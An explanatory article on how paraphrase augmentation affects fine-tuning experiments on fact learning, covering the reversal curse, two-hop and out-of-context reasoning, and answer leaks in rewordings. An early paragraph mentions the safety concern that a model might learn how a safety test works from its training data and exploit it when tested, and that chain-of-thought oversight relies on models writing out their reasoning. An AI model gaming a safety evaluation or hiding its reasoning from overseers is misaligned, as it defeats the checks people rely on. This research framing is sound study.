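# Paraphrase augmentation in experiments on how language models learn facts: why it is needed and how it can spoil the test

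## What do fact-learning experiments test, and where do paraphrases come in?

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text from the words before it during pretraining, a long training run on an enormous collection of documents. It also learns a great many facts from those documents, which is why it can complete "The capital of France is". Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on text chosen for a purpose. In a fact-learning experiment, researchers fine-tune a model on a set of facts, usually invented ones, and then test what it can do with those facts when the prompt does not contain them.

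Researchers mostly want to know whether the model can draw a conclusion that appeared in no training document, rather than whether it can repeat the facts. Some of this interest comes from AI safety. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out that overseers can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning steps it writes before its answer, but that this kind of oversight depends on models needing to write those steps out. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) worried more specifically that a model could learn how a particular safety test works from papers and code in its training data, then exploit this when it takes the test, even though nothing in the prompt describes the test.

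Experimenters use paraphrases when they train a model on the facts. A model that has seen a fact in only one wording can often do little more than repeat it, so they have another language model reword each fact dozens or even hundreds of times, and train on all the versions. This is called paraphrase augmentation. But a rewording can change which entity comes first, add a second fact, or state the conclusion that the model is supposed to reach in the test. A correct answer then no longer shows that the model worked anything out.

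### Why researchers invent the facts

If a test uses real people, a model can answer correctly without combining any facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, discuss a prompt that asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that answers "the United States" may have recalled the year 1984 and then the host of the 1984 Games. It may also have seen Johansson's name near "United States" so often that it associates the two, or it may have ignored her name and produced a country that often follows the words "the country of". Yang and colleagues call the last two routes shortcuts. To rule out the link between Johansson and her country, a researcher would have to search the pretraining data for documents that mention both, but most developers do not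 release that data. Yang and colleagues used a substitute collection of about 4.8 billion public documents.

Invented facts remove the need for the search. No pretraining document links a made-up director to a made-up observatory, so the model can only have learned a link between them from the fine-tuning text, and the experimenter has all of that text. For this reason, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented celebrities in *The Reversal Curse*, among them Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, and the researchers then paired them at random. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that random pairing guards against conflict with the pretraining data and contamination from it. It presumably also makes it harder for one language model to guess which name another would choose for a composer.

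Even when a fact is invented, the model may be able to guess it from a name. If the experimenter named an observatory in the town of Brask "the Brask Observatory", the model could copy the town from the name. Yang and colleagues exclude real cases where the name gives away the answer, such as a question that depends on which country the University of Washington is in.

### Reciting a fact and using it

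One invented fact in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) is that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The model can answer a recall question about Zorvathine's phase behaviour by repeating what it read. A harder question is whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. To answer it, the model has to combine the invented fact with its knowledge from pretraining that liquid nitrogen is far colder than −10 °C, and conclude that the vessel would melt.

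O'Neill and colleagues grade each answer twice. Strict grading requires the conclusion that the question asked for. Lenient grading also accepts an answer that contains the relevant fact and goes no further, so a model that responds to the vessel question with "Zorvathine melts below −10 °C" passes on the lenient standard and fails on the strict one. From the two scores they define

accuracy gap = lenient accuracy − strict accuracy,

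and a large gap means that the model can state the fact but cannot apply it.

Even when a question requires no inference, a model may fail to retrieve a fact it has learned. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, distinguish learning a fact from learning to retrieve it through a given "request form". For example, "The capital of X is" and "- Capital of X:" request the same fact, yet a model may complete the first and fail on the second. A model that gets the vessel question wrong may therefore have been unable to draw the conclusion, or it may have been unable to retrieve the fact from that wording, in which case the test didn't measure its reasoning.

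### Out-of-context reasoning, the reversal curse and two-hop questions

Out-of-context reasoning means using facts learned in training to answer a prompt that does not contain them. In his primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (2026), Owain Evans credits *Taken out of context*, which he co-authored, with the first definition of the term. *Taken out of context* gives an example with invented chatbots. The training documents include the fact that a company called Latent AI makes the chatbot Pangolin and, separately, the fact that Pangolin answers in German. The test prompt asks how Latent AI's assistant would reply to a question about the weather, without using the words "Pangolin" or "German". The model passes if it replies in German. If the prompt had included both facts, the same reply would have been in-context reasoning.

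Definitions of out-of-context reasoning vary a little. Berglund and colleagues, in the chatbot study, require a non-obvious relation between the prompt and the training document, one that takes some understanding of both to see. Evans requires a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning, with none of the steps appearing in the context window (the text in front of the model as it answers). Neither reciting a fact nor reaching a conclusion by writing out the steps counts. Evans concedes that researchers often cannot tell for sure whether a model reasoned or had memorised the response, so for real facts he relies on examples that seem very unlikely to have been in the training data. With invented facts, the experimenter can check the training documents.

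The reversal curse is the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to answer questions that start from B and ask for A. In the example that Berglund, Tong and colleagues use, a model learns from the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space", and then cannot answer the question of who the first woman in space was. To a human reader this is one fact, since identity is symmetric. Next-word training is not symmetric in this way: the sentence trains the model to produce the description after the name, whereas the question needs the name after the description. Write *d* for the description, *n* for the correct name and *n′* for a random other name. The curse then amounts to the claim that

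P(*n* | *d*) is no higher than P(*n′* | *d*),

so the model does not even lean towards the right name. It would be wrong to put this down to a poor grasp of logic, because a model that has "A is B" in its prompt can infer "B is A" perfectly well. The failure concerns what the model takes from training.

A two-hop question requires chaining two facts through a shared entity. Balesni and colleagues give the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?". The first hop leads from the song to John Lennon, and the second from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but is not named in the question. Yang and colleagues write the two facts as r₁(e₁) = e₂ and r₂(e₂) = e₃, where e₂ is the bridge and the answer is r₂(r₁(e₁)).

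Balesni and colleagues test each fact with a one-hop question, and they ask the two-hop question both with and without chain of thought. Once a model has written "John Lennon", the bridge between the two facts, it only needs to recall one more fact to answer. To test whether the model can combine the facts internally, the model must therefore answer without writing out its reasoning.

### The observatory in Brask

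An invented case makes it easier to see what a paraphrase can do to these tests. An experimenter fine-tunes a model on two facts, which stand in separate documents:

- Fact 1: Orla Venn directs the Halden Observatory.
- Fact 2: The Halden Observatory stands in Brask.

The reversal question is "Who directs the Halden Observatory?" It gives the second entity in fact 1 and asks for the first. The observatory has only one director, so the question has a single right answer, just as each description in the celebrity data fits only one person. The two-hop question is "In which town is the observatory that Orla Venn directs?" The bridge entity is the Halden Observatory and the answer is Brask. Both hops follow the order of the training sentences, from Venn to the observatory and from the observatory to Brask, so the reversal curse cannot explain a failure on the two-hop question.

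Each question has a target conclusion, the statement that answers it and that should not appear in the training data. A leak is training text that states the target conclusion or directly trains the association needed to answer the question. Suppose the experimenter now asks a second model for rewordings, and the results include these four sentences.

| Rewording | Reversal question | Two-hop question |
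|---|---|---|
| "Orla Venn is the director of the Halden Observatory" | no leak | no leak |
| "The Halden Observatory is directed by Orla Venn" | leak | no leak |
| "Orla Venn directs the Halden Observatory in Brask" | no leak | leak |
| "Orla Venn works in Brask" | no leak | leak |

The sentence with "is the director of" is a strict paraphrase because it states only the same fact, with the entities in the same order. The passive sentence contains the answer to the reversal question, in the order that the question tests. It doesn't spoil the two-hop test, because it doesn't mention Brask.

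The merged sentence, which adds "in Brask", is true and doesn't affect the reversal test. But it puts Venn and Brask in the same sentence, so the model can learn a direct link from one to the other. The same shortcut makes the Johansson question hard to interpret, but here the experimenter has put it into the training data.

"Orla Venn works in Brask" is easier to miss because it does not mention the observatory or match the wording of the answer, but it still trains the association between Venn and Brask. A paraphraser given only fact 1 would have no source for the town's name. A paraphraser given both facts can easily write the sentence by making the two-hop inference that the experimenter meant to test in the other model.

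### Faithful paraphrases and safe ones

A passive paraphrase can spoil a reversal test even when it is accurate by ordinary standards. Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, count sentences as paraphrases if they convey approximately the same meaning in different words, and they list 25 operations that produce them. One is switching from active to passive ("Pat loves Chris" becomes "Chris is loved by Pat"), which they say "often generates the most strictly meaning-preserving paraphrase". The passive would also meet the narrower standard they attribute to logicians, exact equivalence of meaning. So an experimenter could instruct a model to preserve the meaning, check every output for accuracy, find no errors, and still have put the answer to the reversal question in the training data. Paraphrases for this test also have to keep the entities in their original order.

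Besides the passive, Bhagat and Hovy accept converse pairs, such as "Google bought YouTube" and "YouTube was sold to Google", and substitutions that rest on implication or outside knowledge. *Towards Human Understanding of Paraphrase Types in Large Language Models* (2024) includes changes of order and the addition or deletion of words among its paraphrase types. A model that reverses and expands sentences when asked for varied paraphrases is therefore doing what linguists would expect. Bhagat and Hovy suggest that which paraphrases are useful probably depends on the application. In a fact-learning experiment, the application is a particular test, and a paraphrase is safe for that test if it contains no leak for it. Judging safety therefore requires knowing the test question, while faithfulness can be judged by comparing the paraphrase with the original sentence.

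A paraphrase can also be loose without spoiling the test. One rewording in *The Reversal Curse* calls Daphne Barrington "the acclaimed director of the virtual reality masterpiece". The original sentence doesn't mention acclaim or virtual reality, but her name still comes before the description, and the added details don't help with the reversed question.

In the chatbot study, putting the behaviour before the chatbot's name did not spoil the test. Berglund and colleagues used ChatGPT to reword "The Pangolin AI replies in German" as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", which puts the language first. This would have been a leak if they had planned to ask which chatbot speaks German, but their test went from the chatbot to the behaviour. The danger was a rewording that included a sample of the behaviour, such as a reply in German, so they checked the rewordings by hand for such samples.

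### Two demands on the same text

The experimenter has to teach the facts well enough for the model to use them, without using text that teaches the answer. Balesni and colleagues warn of both "spurious failures", which may come from artificial set-ups unlike the training of leading models, and "spurious successes", which come from memorisation and shortcuts. Fine-tuning on one bare sentence per fact risks spurious failures, since the model may never have learned the fact in a usable form, while unrestricted paraphrasing risks spurious successes. One-hop questions help with the first problem because they show whether the model can retrieve each fact when asked directly, though only for the wordings the experimenter tried.

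Strict paraphrases keep the answer out of the training text, but they also make the text less natural. Berglund, Tong and colleagues note that people often vary the order of elements in a sentence or paragraph. People also mention related facts together, so a model in pretraining will often see a fact stated in both directions and alongside others. If a model trained only on strict paraphrases fails, the restricted text may be the cause, but if this variation is allowed and the model succeeds, the answer may already have been in its training text.

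## Do models need paraphrases to learn a fact?

Berglund and colleagues began their chatbot experiments without paraphrases, and the model failed to answer as the chatbots would. There were seven chatbots, each with a one-sentence description of its task. Pangolin, for example, replies in German, Aardvark gives the international calling code of a country, and Albatross answers every question incorrectly. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3-175B on 300 identical copies of each description, for up to five epochs (passes through the training data). Each test prompt then named a chatbot and asked it a question without describing its task, and the model had to answer as that chatbot.

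The model averaged at most 6% correct answers across the seven tasks, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues doubt that this difference is real and attribute it to noise in the automatic grading of one task. More repetition didn't help, since the model scored higher after one epoch than after five.

Training on 300 different rewordings of each description instead raised accuracy to 17%. That is still low, but not every error means that the model failed to learn a description. A model that has learned what Aardvark does will still give a wrong answer if it hasn't learned the calling code for Zimbabwe.

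### What "necessary and sufficient" covers

In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues held the size of the training set fixed and varied the share of documents that were rewordings rather than copies. Accuracy was about 0% with no rewordings, but significantly above the untrained model's 2% when 10% of the documents were rewordings. The gain therefore did not come from more text.

The training set in this experiment also contained "auxiliary demonstrations", which are worked examples of three other chatbots doing their tasks. The model might learn from these that a chatbot's description predicts its behaviour, and then apply that to the seven chatbots in the test. But the model stayed at the floor when it had demonstrations and no rewordings, and it reached the 17% with rewordings and no demonstrations. Berglund and colleagues therefore call paraphrasing "necessary and sufficient for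 out-of-context reasoning in our setup".

Berglund and colleagues call paraphrases "sufficient" because the model trained on them beat the untrained baseline, but it was still unreliable, failing five times out of six. They call paraphrases "necessary" because the model failed without them under the training conditions they tried. Another learning rate or another way of presenting the facts might have worked. It is also unclear which property of the paraphrases helped, since they varied in style, some put the task before the chatbot's name, and some added information that the original sentence lacked. Berglund and colleagues leave the questions of why paraphrases help, and which kinds do, to future work.

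### Adding paraphrases one at a time

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, measured how accuracy changes as the number of paraphrases grows. They used Wikipedia passages about events in the United States between August and November 2023, which were too recent for the models to have seen. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each passage, as well as multiple-choice questions about the passages, of which 910 remained after selection and a manual check. Accuracy rose with every added paraphrase for all three models they fine-tuned.

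Llama2 7B scored 35.3% before fine-tuning, 21.9% after fine-tuning on the original passages and 39.2% after fine-tuning with paraphrases. Most of the 17-point gain from adding paraphrases made up for damage from the ordinary fine-tuning, which had pushed the model below the 25% that guessing would achieve. Compared with the untouched models, fine-tuning with paraphrases gained about 4 points for Llama2 7B and about 11 for Mistral 7B. When Ovadia and colleagues put relevant passages in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, Mistral 7B reached 87.5%. The questions were therefore answerable, and fine-tuning had not turned most of what the passages contained into usable knowledge.

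Ovadia and colleagues did not hold the total amount of text fixed, so adding paraphrases also added text about each event. Some of the steady rise may therefore be due to repetition, and they discuss it as repetition themselves. Their experiment is weaker evidence than the chatbot experiment that variety matters, but better evidence that the benefit grows gradually.

Two years later, the same lead authors found in *Knowledge-Instruct* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2025) that the benefit of paraphrases can level off early. They invented 23 companies, had GPT-4o write documents about them, and asked 690 open-ended questions. Their method splits each document into single facts, makes sure each fact names the company or product it is about, rewords it, and turns every version into a reply to a request such as "Tell me a fact about" the company. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the original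 statement of each fact alone, then added paraphrases up to a total of five. Accuracy improved at first and began to flatten at around three.

Three paraphrases may not be enough in general. In the same study, a model trained on whole documents, each reworded 100 times with ten different prompts, answered 17.7% of the questions correctly. The full method, which reworded each fact separately a handful of times, reached 81.8%. The two differ in several ways besides the number of rewordings, including the question-and-answer format, so the comparison can't identify the cause of the gap.

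The "original only" condition may also have contained more than one wording of some facts. The model that extracted the facts made several passes over each document, and Ovadia and colleagues say that it sometimes extracted the same fact again, which works as a natural form of paraphrasing. If some of these repeats survived the removal of duplicates, the condition averaged slightly more than one wording per fact.

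### Reciting the trained sentence

How much variety in wording a model needs depends on the task. It needs very little to complete a sentence much like the one it trained on. *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) describes a test where each fact appeared 100 times in a pretraining corpus, in either ten wordings with ten copies each or 100 wordings with one copy each. The number of wordings made little difference to how well larger models retained the facts.

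Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, compared repetition with paraphrasing directly. They continued the pretraining of OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 36 documents it had not seen, a mix of computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports. In one condition, the model trained repeatedly on the source documents. In another, it cycled through each source and nine paraphrases written by GPT-4.1. The total amount of text about the documents was the same in both conditions. In the factual test, the model had to supply the final phrase of a sentence that closely followed one in the source.

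On this test, repetition was, if anything, slightly better than paraphrasing. In the run closest to the original pretraining conditions, the 7-billion-parameter model assigned the correct phrase a log-probability of −16.30 before training, −10.00 after repetition and −10.33 after paraphrases (closer to zero is better). Lee and colleagues also found that paraphrasing helped only at smaller batch sizes (the amount of text processed before each weight update). They suggest this may explain why earlier studies disagreed about its value.

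### Answering a question in new words

The retrieval failures that Jang and colleagues describe also appear in a very small test in *User as Engram* (2026), which writes facts into a model by local edits to its weights. Each of four facts was written in one phrasing and tested with five others, and the model answered 10 of the 20 test questions correctly. Success depended largely on whether the test phrasing ended in the same words as the trained one. Writing each fact under all five test phrasings raised the score to 20 out of 20, but the test then no longer measured recall under new phrasings.

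This problem can disappear when the training data includes many rewordings of a fact. Berglund and colleagues tested whether their models could state a chatbot's task when the prompt asked for it in a form absent from the training data. With enough data, even the smallest models did this as well as possible, though they remained poor at carrying out the task.

Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, show that a model can get most of the way without any rewordings of the fact it has to recall. Their method, which they call "memorize-then-generalize", has two phases:

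1. The model learns invented pairs by rote, with a meaningless symbol in place of the relation. One training line consists of the name Gene Finley, the symbol, and the name Cody Ross. All pairs with the same relation share a symbol.
2. The model trains on an ordinary question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", for some of the pairs. This gives the symbol a meaning.

For each of five relations, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 pairs for 20 epochs, then on one question wording for 50 of those pairs for one epoch. They report 76% accuracy on facts left out of the second phase, tested with ten unseen question wordings. Accuracy rose to 93% with two wordings in the second phase, and using more, up to ten, did not improve it. For the relation between a book and its author, a second phase of eight epochs on one pair with one question wording was enough to reach about 75% accuracy.

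The model still had to learn how people ask for a mother or an author, but it could learn this from other facts. In the observatory example, the experimenter would train the model on varied sentences about other directors and mention Orla Venn in only one plain statement. No paraphraser would rewrite that statement, so none could put Brask next to her name. Wu and colleagues did not propose this as a protection against leaks, and it works only if the experimenter has many facts with the same relation.

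The accuracy measure is also somewhat lenient. An answer counts as correct if the right name appears anywhere in the next 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and by this measure the model already scored 36% after the rote phase, before it had seen any real questions. The results look weaker when measured by the probability of the right name. For left-out facts, that probability rose from 0.18 to 0.79 with the trained question wording, but only from about zero to 0.17 with new wordings.

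Models that learned by rote first also scored far higher than models given ordinary fine-tuning when both had one question wording and the same amount of training text. With ten wordings, both methods reached about 90%, but ordinary fine-tuning needed twice as much text. So paraphrases help a model answer new questions after ordinary fine-tuning, but a different training procedure can replace most of them.

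### Drawing an inference from one wording

*Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) presents the clearest challenge to the claim that inference requires paraphrases. Each new fact appears as one prompt with one continuation, such as "John Doe lives in" followed by "Tokyo". The test prompt is "The people in the city John Doe is from speak", so the model has to combine the new fact with its existing knowledge that people in Tokyo speak Japanese. In a second dataset, the new fact is the second step of the inference. The model learns who the mayor of Tokyo is, and the test asks for the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

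Feng and colleagues score a model by where it ranks the correct continuation among a set of candidates, counting from zero, so a mean rank of 0 is perfect. OLMo-7b's mean ranks on the two sets of inferences were 9.25 and 9.50 without fine-tuning, and 0.00 and 1.80 after fine-tuning on the facts alone.

This result shows that a model can draw at least some inferences from a fact it has seen in only one wording. It does not contradict the chatbot result, because ranking a short list of candidates is easier than producing a whole reply in character. The model had also presumably met the link from Tokyo to Japanese in many forms during pretraining.

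Whether it does so can depend on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Feng and colleagues often saw the inference only at certain learning rates, and they concentrated on the rates where it appeared most reliably. That is a reasonable way to show that the inference is possible, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary training run would produce it. And if a model trained on one wording at one learning rate cannot use the fact, the cause may be the learning rate rather than the lack of paraphrases.

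A second experiment shows that a model can recall facts well but use them poorly in inferences. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same facts with the first 24 layers frozen, so that only the last 8 could change. The model still ranked every fact first, but its mean rank on the inferences about language worsened from 0.00 to 6.50. Freezing the last 8 layers instead barely affected those inferences but seriously harmed the ones about mayors. The wording was identical in every case, so the difference came from where in the network the model stored the facts.

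Feng and colleagues also studied how a model learns to draw such inferences. They made up two relations, "dax" and "wug", and assigned an animal to each city. If Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained a model on many such facts and their implications, then on dax facts about new people, and tested whether it could produce the matching wug statements. It did much better when the implications in the first stage came after the facts, or were mixed in with them, than when they all came first. The model learned the first-stage material in all three orders.

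Their explanation is that a model learns to use stored facts when it is trained on consequences of facts it already knows. If so, a model could use a fact it had seen in only one wording, provided it had practised the same kind of inference on other facts. The auxiliary demonstrations in the chatbot study were meant to give similar practice, but they did not help without paraphrases. However, they covered only three chatbots, each with a different task, whereas the dax facts covered 80 names and one shared rule.

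Rote learning has helped less with inference than with recall. Wu and colleagues taught a model who was whose mother and where each child had studied, then asked where a given mother's child had studied. Accuracy was 14% without a rote phase, still 14% after 5, 10 and 15 epochs of one, and 36% after 20. They conclude that deeper memorisation helps, but the evidence is mostly the rise between 15 and 20 epochs. With both facts in the prompt, the model reached 95%. On reversal questions about mothers, accuracy rose from 0% to 26% after the second phase, which trained the model on reversed versions of some of the other pairs.

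### When more paraphrases don't help

In the runs that tested near-verbatim recall, Lee and colleagues also asked questions that required the model to combine statements in a document to reach a conclusion it doesn't state. On the multiple-choice version, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.1% after repetition and 41.7% with nine paraphrases, a difference of about one question out of 322. It scored 50.9% when it trained instead on blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages that GPT-5-mini wrote about the same documents. These texts both reword and explain the material, so we can infer little from this gain about what strict paraphrases could do.

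A model can recall a fact and still be unable to use it. O'Neill and colleagues find that further repetition of a single statement of the fact doesn't consistently improve answers to questions that apply it. More wordings might help, but the obstacle may instead be what the model knew beforehand. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, trained eleven models on invented relations built on real ones. In one, every place in Europe has the crab as its emblem and every place in Asia has the zebra. The model learns the emblems of some places, without being told the rule, and then has to name the emblem of a place left out of the training, such as Munich.

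Every trained example appeared in four wordings, and a fifth was used for the test. The models learned all the trained examples perfectly, but how well they extended the pattern to new cases varied greatly across the 70 relations. Mehri and Schütze found that the best predictor of success on new cases was how well a simple linear classifier could read the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's internal activations before fine-tuning. Within each model, the two correlated at 0.87 to 0.92. This measure predicted success better than the model's ability to recall the original fact did.

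This is a correlation, and guessing a pattern from examples is a different task from chaining two stated facts. Still, every relation had the same number of wordings, so that number can't explain the differences between relations. In a two-hop test that joins an invented fact to a real one, more paraphrases of the invented fact may not help if the model has stored the real one in a form it can't combine with other facts.

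### How many paraphrases are enough?

The table lists the studies that compared fewer wordings with more. Numbers in brackets are counts of wordings or added paraphrases.

| Study | Model | Task | Fewer wordings | More wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues | GPT-3-175B | Act on a chatbot's description | at most 6% (1, copied 300 times) | 17% (300) |
| Ovadia and colleagues, 2023 | Mistral 7B | Multiple-choice questions on news | 50.4% (original only) | 58.8% (10 paraphrases) |
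| Ovadia and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Open questions on invented companies | 4.2% (original documents) | 17.7% (100 rewordings per document) |
| Ovadia and colleagues, 2025 | Phi-4-14B | Open questions on invented companies | 9.4% (original documents) | 13.3% (100 rewordings per document) |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Recall under new question wordings, after rote learning | 76% (1) | 93% (2), 91% (10) |
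| Lee and colleagues | OLMo-2 7B | Multiple-choice recall from documents | 37.2% (source only) | 37.5% (9 paraphrases) |
| Lee and colleagues | OLMo-2 7B | Multiple-choice inference from documents | 42.1% (source only) | 41.7% (9 paraphrases) |

The scores aren't comparable from row to row, because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. The comparison between fewer and more wordings is also better controlled in some rows than in others. Berglund and colleagues kept the number of documents the same, and Lee and colleagues kept the amount of text the same, yet paraphrases had a clear effect in the first study and almost none in the second. One plausible reason is that the chatbot descriptions were single bare sentences, while a research paper or a court opinion already repeats its main points in different words, so nine paraphrases of it may add little variety.

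Experimenters often generate far more text than these results seem to require. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes a dataset with 200 to 300 short documents per invented entity in each language. It cites Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's work with invented biographies as evidence that five versions can be enough, but explains that it uses more to match natural text more closely. The documents include advertisements and forum replies that "state or imply" the fact, so they go well beyond strict paraphrase.

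The number of paraphrases a model needs varies between experiments. An experimenter can find a reasonable number by adding strict paraphrases in steps and, after each step, asking one-hop questions in wordings that the training data lacks. Once scores on these questions stop rising, the model can probably retrieve the fact. If it still fails to use the fact, as the small chatbot models did, it makes sense to try other learning rates before generating hundreds more paraphrases.

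Using more paraphrases of a fact also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each paraphrase has an independent 1% chance of including the target conclusion. The chance of at least one leak among *n* paraphrases is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5% for five paraphrases and about 95% for 300.

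## Why does rewording a fact make it easier to use?

The usual explanation is that rewording changes which words the model relies on to produce the answer. Suppose the observatory experiment includes a short profile of the director: "Orla Venn grew up in Tolm. She studied chemistry. She directs the Halden Observatory." During training, the model learns to predict "Halden" from all the words before it. If it sees no other profile of Venn, "Tolm" and "chemistry" predict the word as well as her name does, so training doesn't favour the name.

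The test question, "Which observatory does Orla Venn direct?", doesn't contain the words "Tolm" or "chemistry". A model that relies on those words to recall the observatory can recite the whole profile and still fail to answer.

If the model trains on many versions of the profile, some begin with the observatory and end with Tolm, and "directs" becomes "runs" or "heads". Her name is then the only cue that always comes before the answer. If *a* is the answer, *n* is the name and *w* is the other words before the answer, a single version trains the model to raise P(*a* | *n*, *w*) for one particular *w*. Many versions train it to raise P(*a* | *n*, *w*₁), P(*a* | *n*, *w*₂) and so on, and the simplest way to fit them all is to let *a* depend on *n* alone. The test question supplies one more *w*. This doesn't help with the reversal question, because her name is never the answer in any of the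 versions.

### 100,000 invented biographies

The best-known evidence for this account comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a city of work. They drew the attributes at random, except that the employer's headquarters determined the city of work. A program wrote one sentence per attribute, choosing from about 50 templates for each attribute. In the basic dataset, every person has one biography, the six sentences always come in the same order, and the full name appears only in the first.

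Allen-Zhu and Li trained a small model from scratch on these biographies alone. They then fine-tuned it on questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" for half the people and tested it on the other half. The model had seen biographies of the people in the test but no questions about them. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

After pretraining, the model predicted the attributes in the biographies with well over 99% accuracy, yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions. A larger model trained for longer, which saw each person about 1,350 times, failed in the same way. More than half of the correct answers were birth dates, the one attribute that always came straight after the name, but the model got only 33% of the birth dates right.

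Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the biographies by writing several versions of each with new templates, shuffling the sentences, or replacing every pronoun with the person's full name.

| Biographies per person | What varies for each person | Accuracy on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | Nothing | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | Nothing | 4.4% |
| Five, in the standard order | Wording | 41% |
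| Five, with the same six sentences | Order | 70% |
| Five | Wording and order | 96.6% |

Repeating the full name also helped, as the account would lead us to expect, because it puts the name next to every attribute.

Every model trained for the same number of steps, so a model with five biographies per person trained on each one about a fifth as often. The gains therefore came from variety, not from extra training. Changing the order of the facts helped more than changing the wording, probably because five reworded biographies in the standard order still place the same facts before the employer. Rewording a multi-fact document sentence by sentence, without reordering the facts, may leave most of the problem unsolved.

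Shuffling a single biography made accuracy worse. Allen-Zhu and Li say only that it makes the knowledge harder to extract, but the account above suggests a reason. Each person still has only one biography, so the words before each attribute stay the same and are as reliable a cue as the name. Shuffling also means the birth date no longer always follows the name, which was the one advantage the model had. Shuffling helps when the model sees the same person's facts in more than one order.

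### Variety in facts about other people

A model can also learn to rely on a person's name by training on biographies of other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied and shuffled biographies, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one shuffled biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies written by the language model Llama, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

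The added text had to resemble the biographies. Accuracy remained poor when Allen-Zhu and Li added Wikipedia and books instead of celebrity biographies, and celebrity biographies helped less when their format differed from that of the other biographies. This may explain why a model trained on much of the internet can still need paraphrases of an invented fact. Its training data describes many real people in many ways, but perhaps not in the format of the experimenter's documents.

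Adding questions to the pretraining data also worked as a substitute for paraphrases. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on all the biographies together with questions about half of the people, it correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with one biography per person. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) confirms the benefit of mixing biographies and questions for models that already had ordinary pretraining (Llama-3.2 3B, Pythia 2.8B and Qwen-3 4B). Fine-tuning on biographies first and questions second led to rote memorisation, while mixing the two gave the models knowledge they could use to answer new questions.

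### Where an attribute becomes readable

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to test whether varied wording ties an attribute to the person's name. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal state, the list of numbers it computes at each token. Their probes were nearly linear. Each one scored the possible answers using weighted sums of those numbers, and the pretrained model stayed fixed except for a small adjustment to its input layer. If a probe this simple can find Anya Forger's employer in the state, the model has already done most of the computation needed to retrieve it.

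One experiment used probes placed just before each of the six attributes in a biography to try to read all the attributes from each position. With one biography per person, the probe identified the employer about 2% of the time from earlier positions and 99.5% of the time from the position immediately before it. The model had stored the employer, but the probe could recover it only after the model had read almost everything that preceded it. With five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the probe could read all six attributes with nearly 100% accuracy from the first position, before the text had stated any of them.

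Another kind of probe took only the person's full name as input. Across the datasets, its accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on the test questions. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that fine-tuning on questions may be unable to help if pretraining hasn't tied an attribute to the name. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) suggests a possible reason, presenting evidence that fine-tuning on new facts mostly changes the feed-forward layers, which store associations, while the attention patterns, which determine what the model draws from earlier words, stay fairly stable.

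A probe shows where information is readable but doesn't prove that the model uses it there. Allen-Zhu and Li tested the account more directly by varying the wording and shuffling the sentences in each biography, but keeping them in pairs, so that the employer always came before the city of work and the university before the subject. The probe read the second attribute in a pair much more accurately once the text had stated the first. Giving each person five biographies weakened this dependence but didn't remove it. So even in quite varied text, the model kept using a cue other than the name if that cue stayed constant.

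Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar preference in a model trained to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. The model did well on birth dates but poorly on birth cities. They attribute the poor result on cities to the state abbreviation next to each one, which was an easier cue than the person's name.

The city of work was the hardest attribute in all the template-written datasets, although every biography stated it. Allen-Zhu and Li think that the model linked the city to the employer, which determines it, instead of to the person. The same could happen with the merged sentence "Orla Venn directs the Halden Observatory in Brask". If the model linked Brask mainly to the observatory, the sentence would be a weaker shortcut from Venn to Brask than it appears.

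### Overfitting as another explanation

Lee and colleagues attribute some of the benefit of paraphrases to reduced overfitting instead. In their small-batch runs, repeating the source document improved performance on inference questions for about 20 exposures, after which the model overfitted and performance fell sharply. With nine paraphrases, it kept improving for about 40 exposures. Larger batches, which mix in more unrelated text, also prevented the sharp fall, and at a batch size of 256, repetition did nearly as well as paraphrasing.

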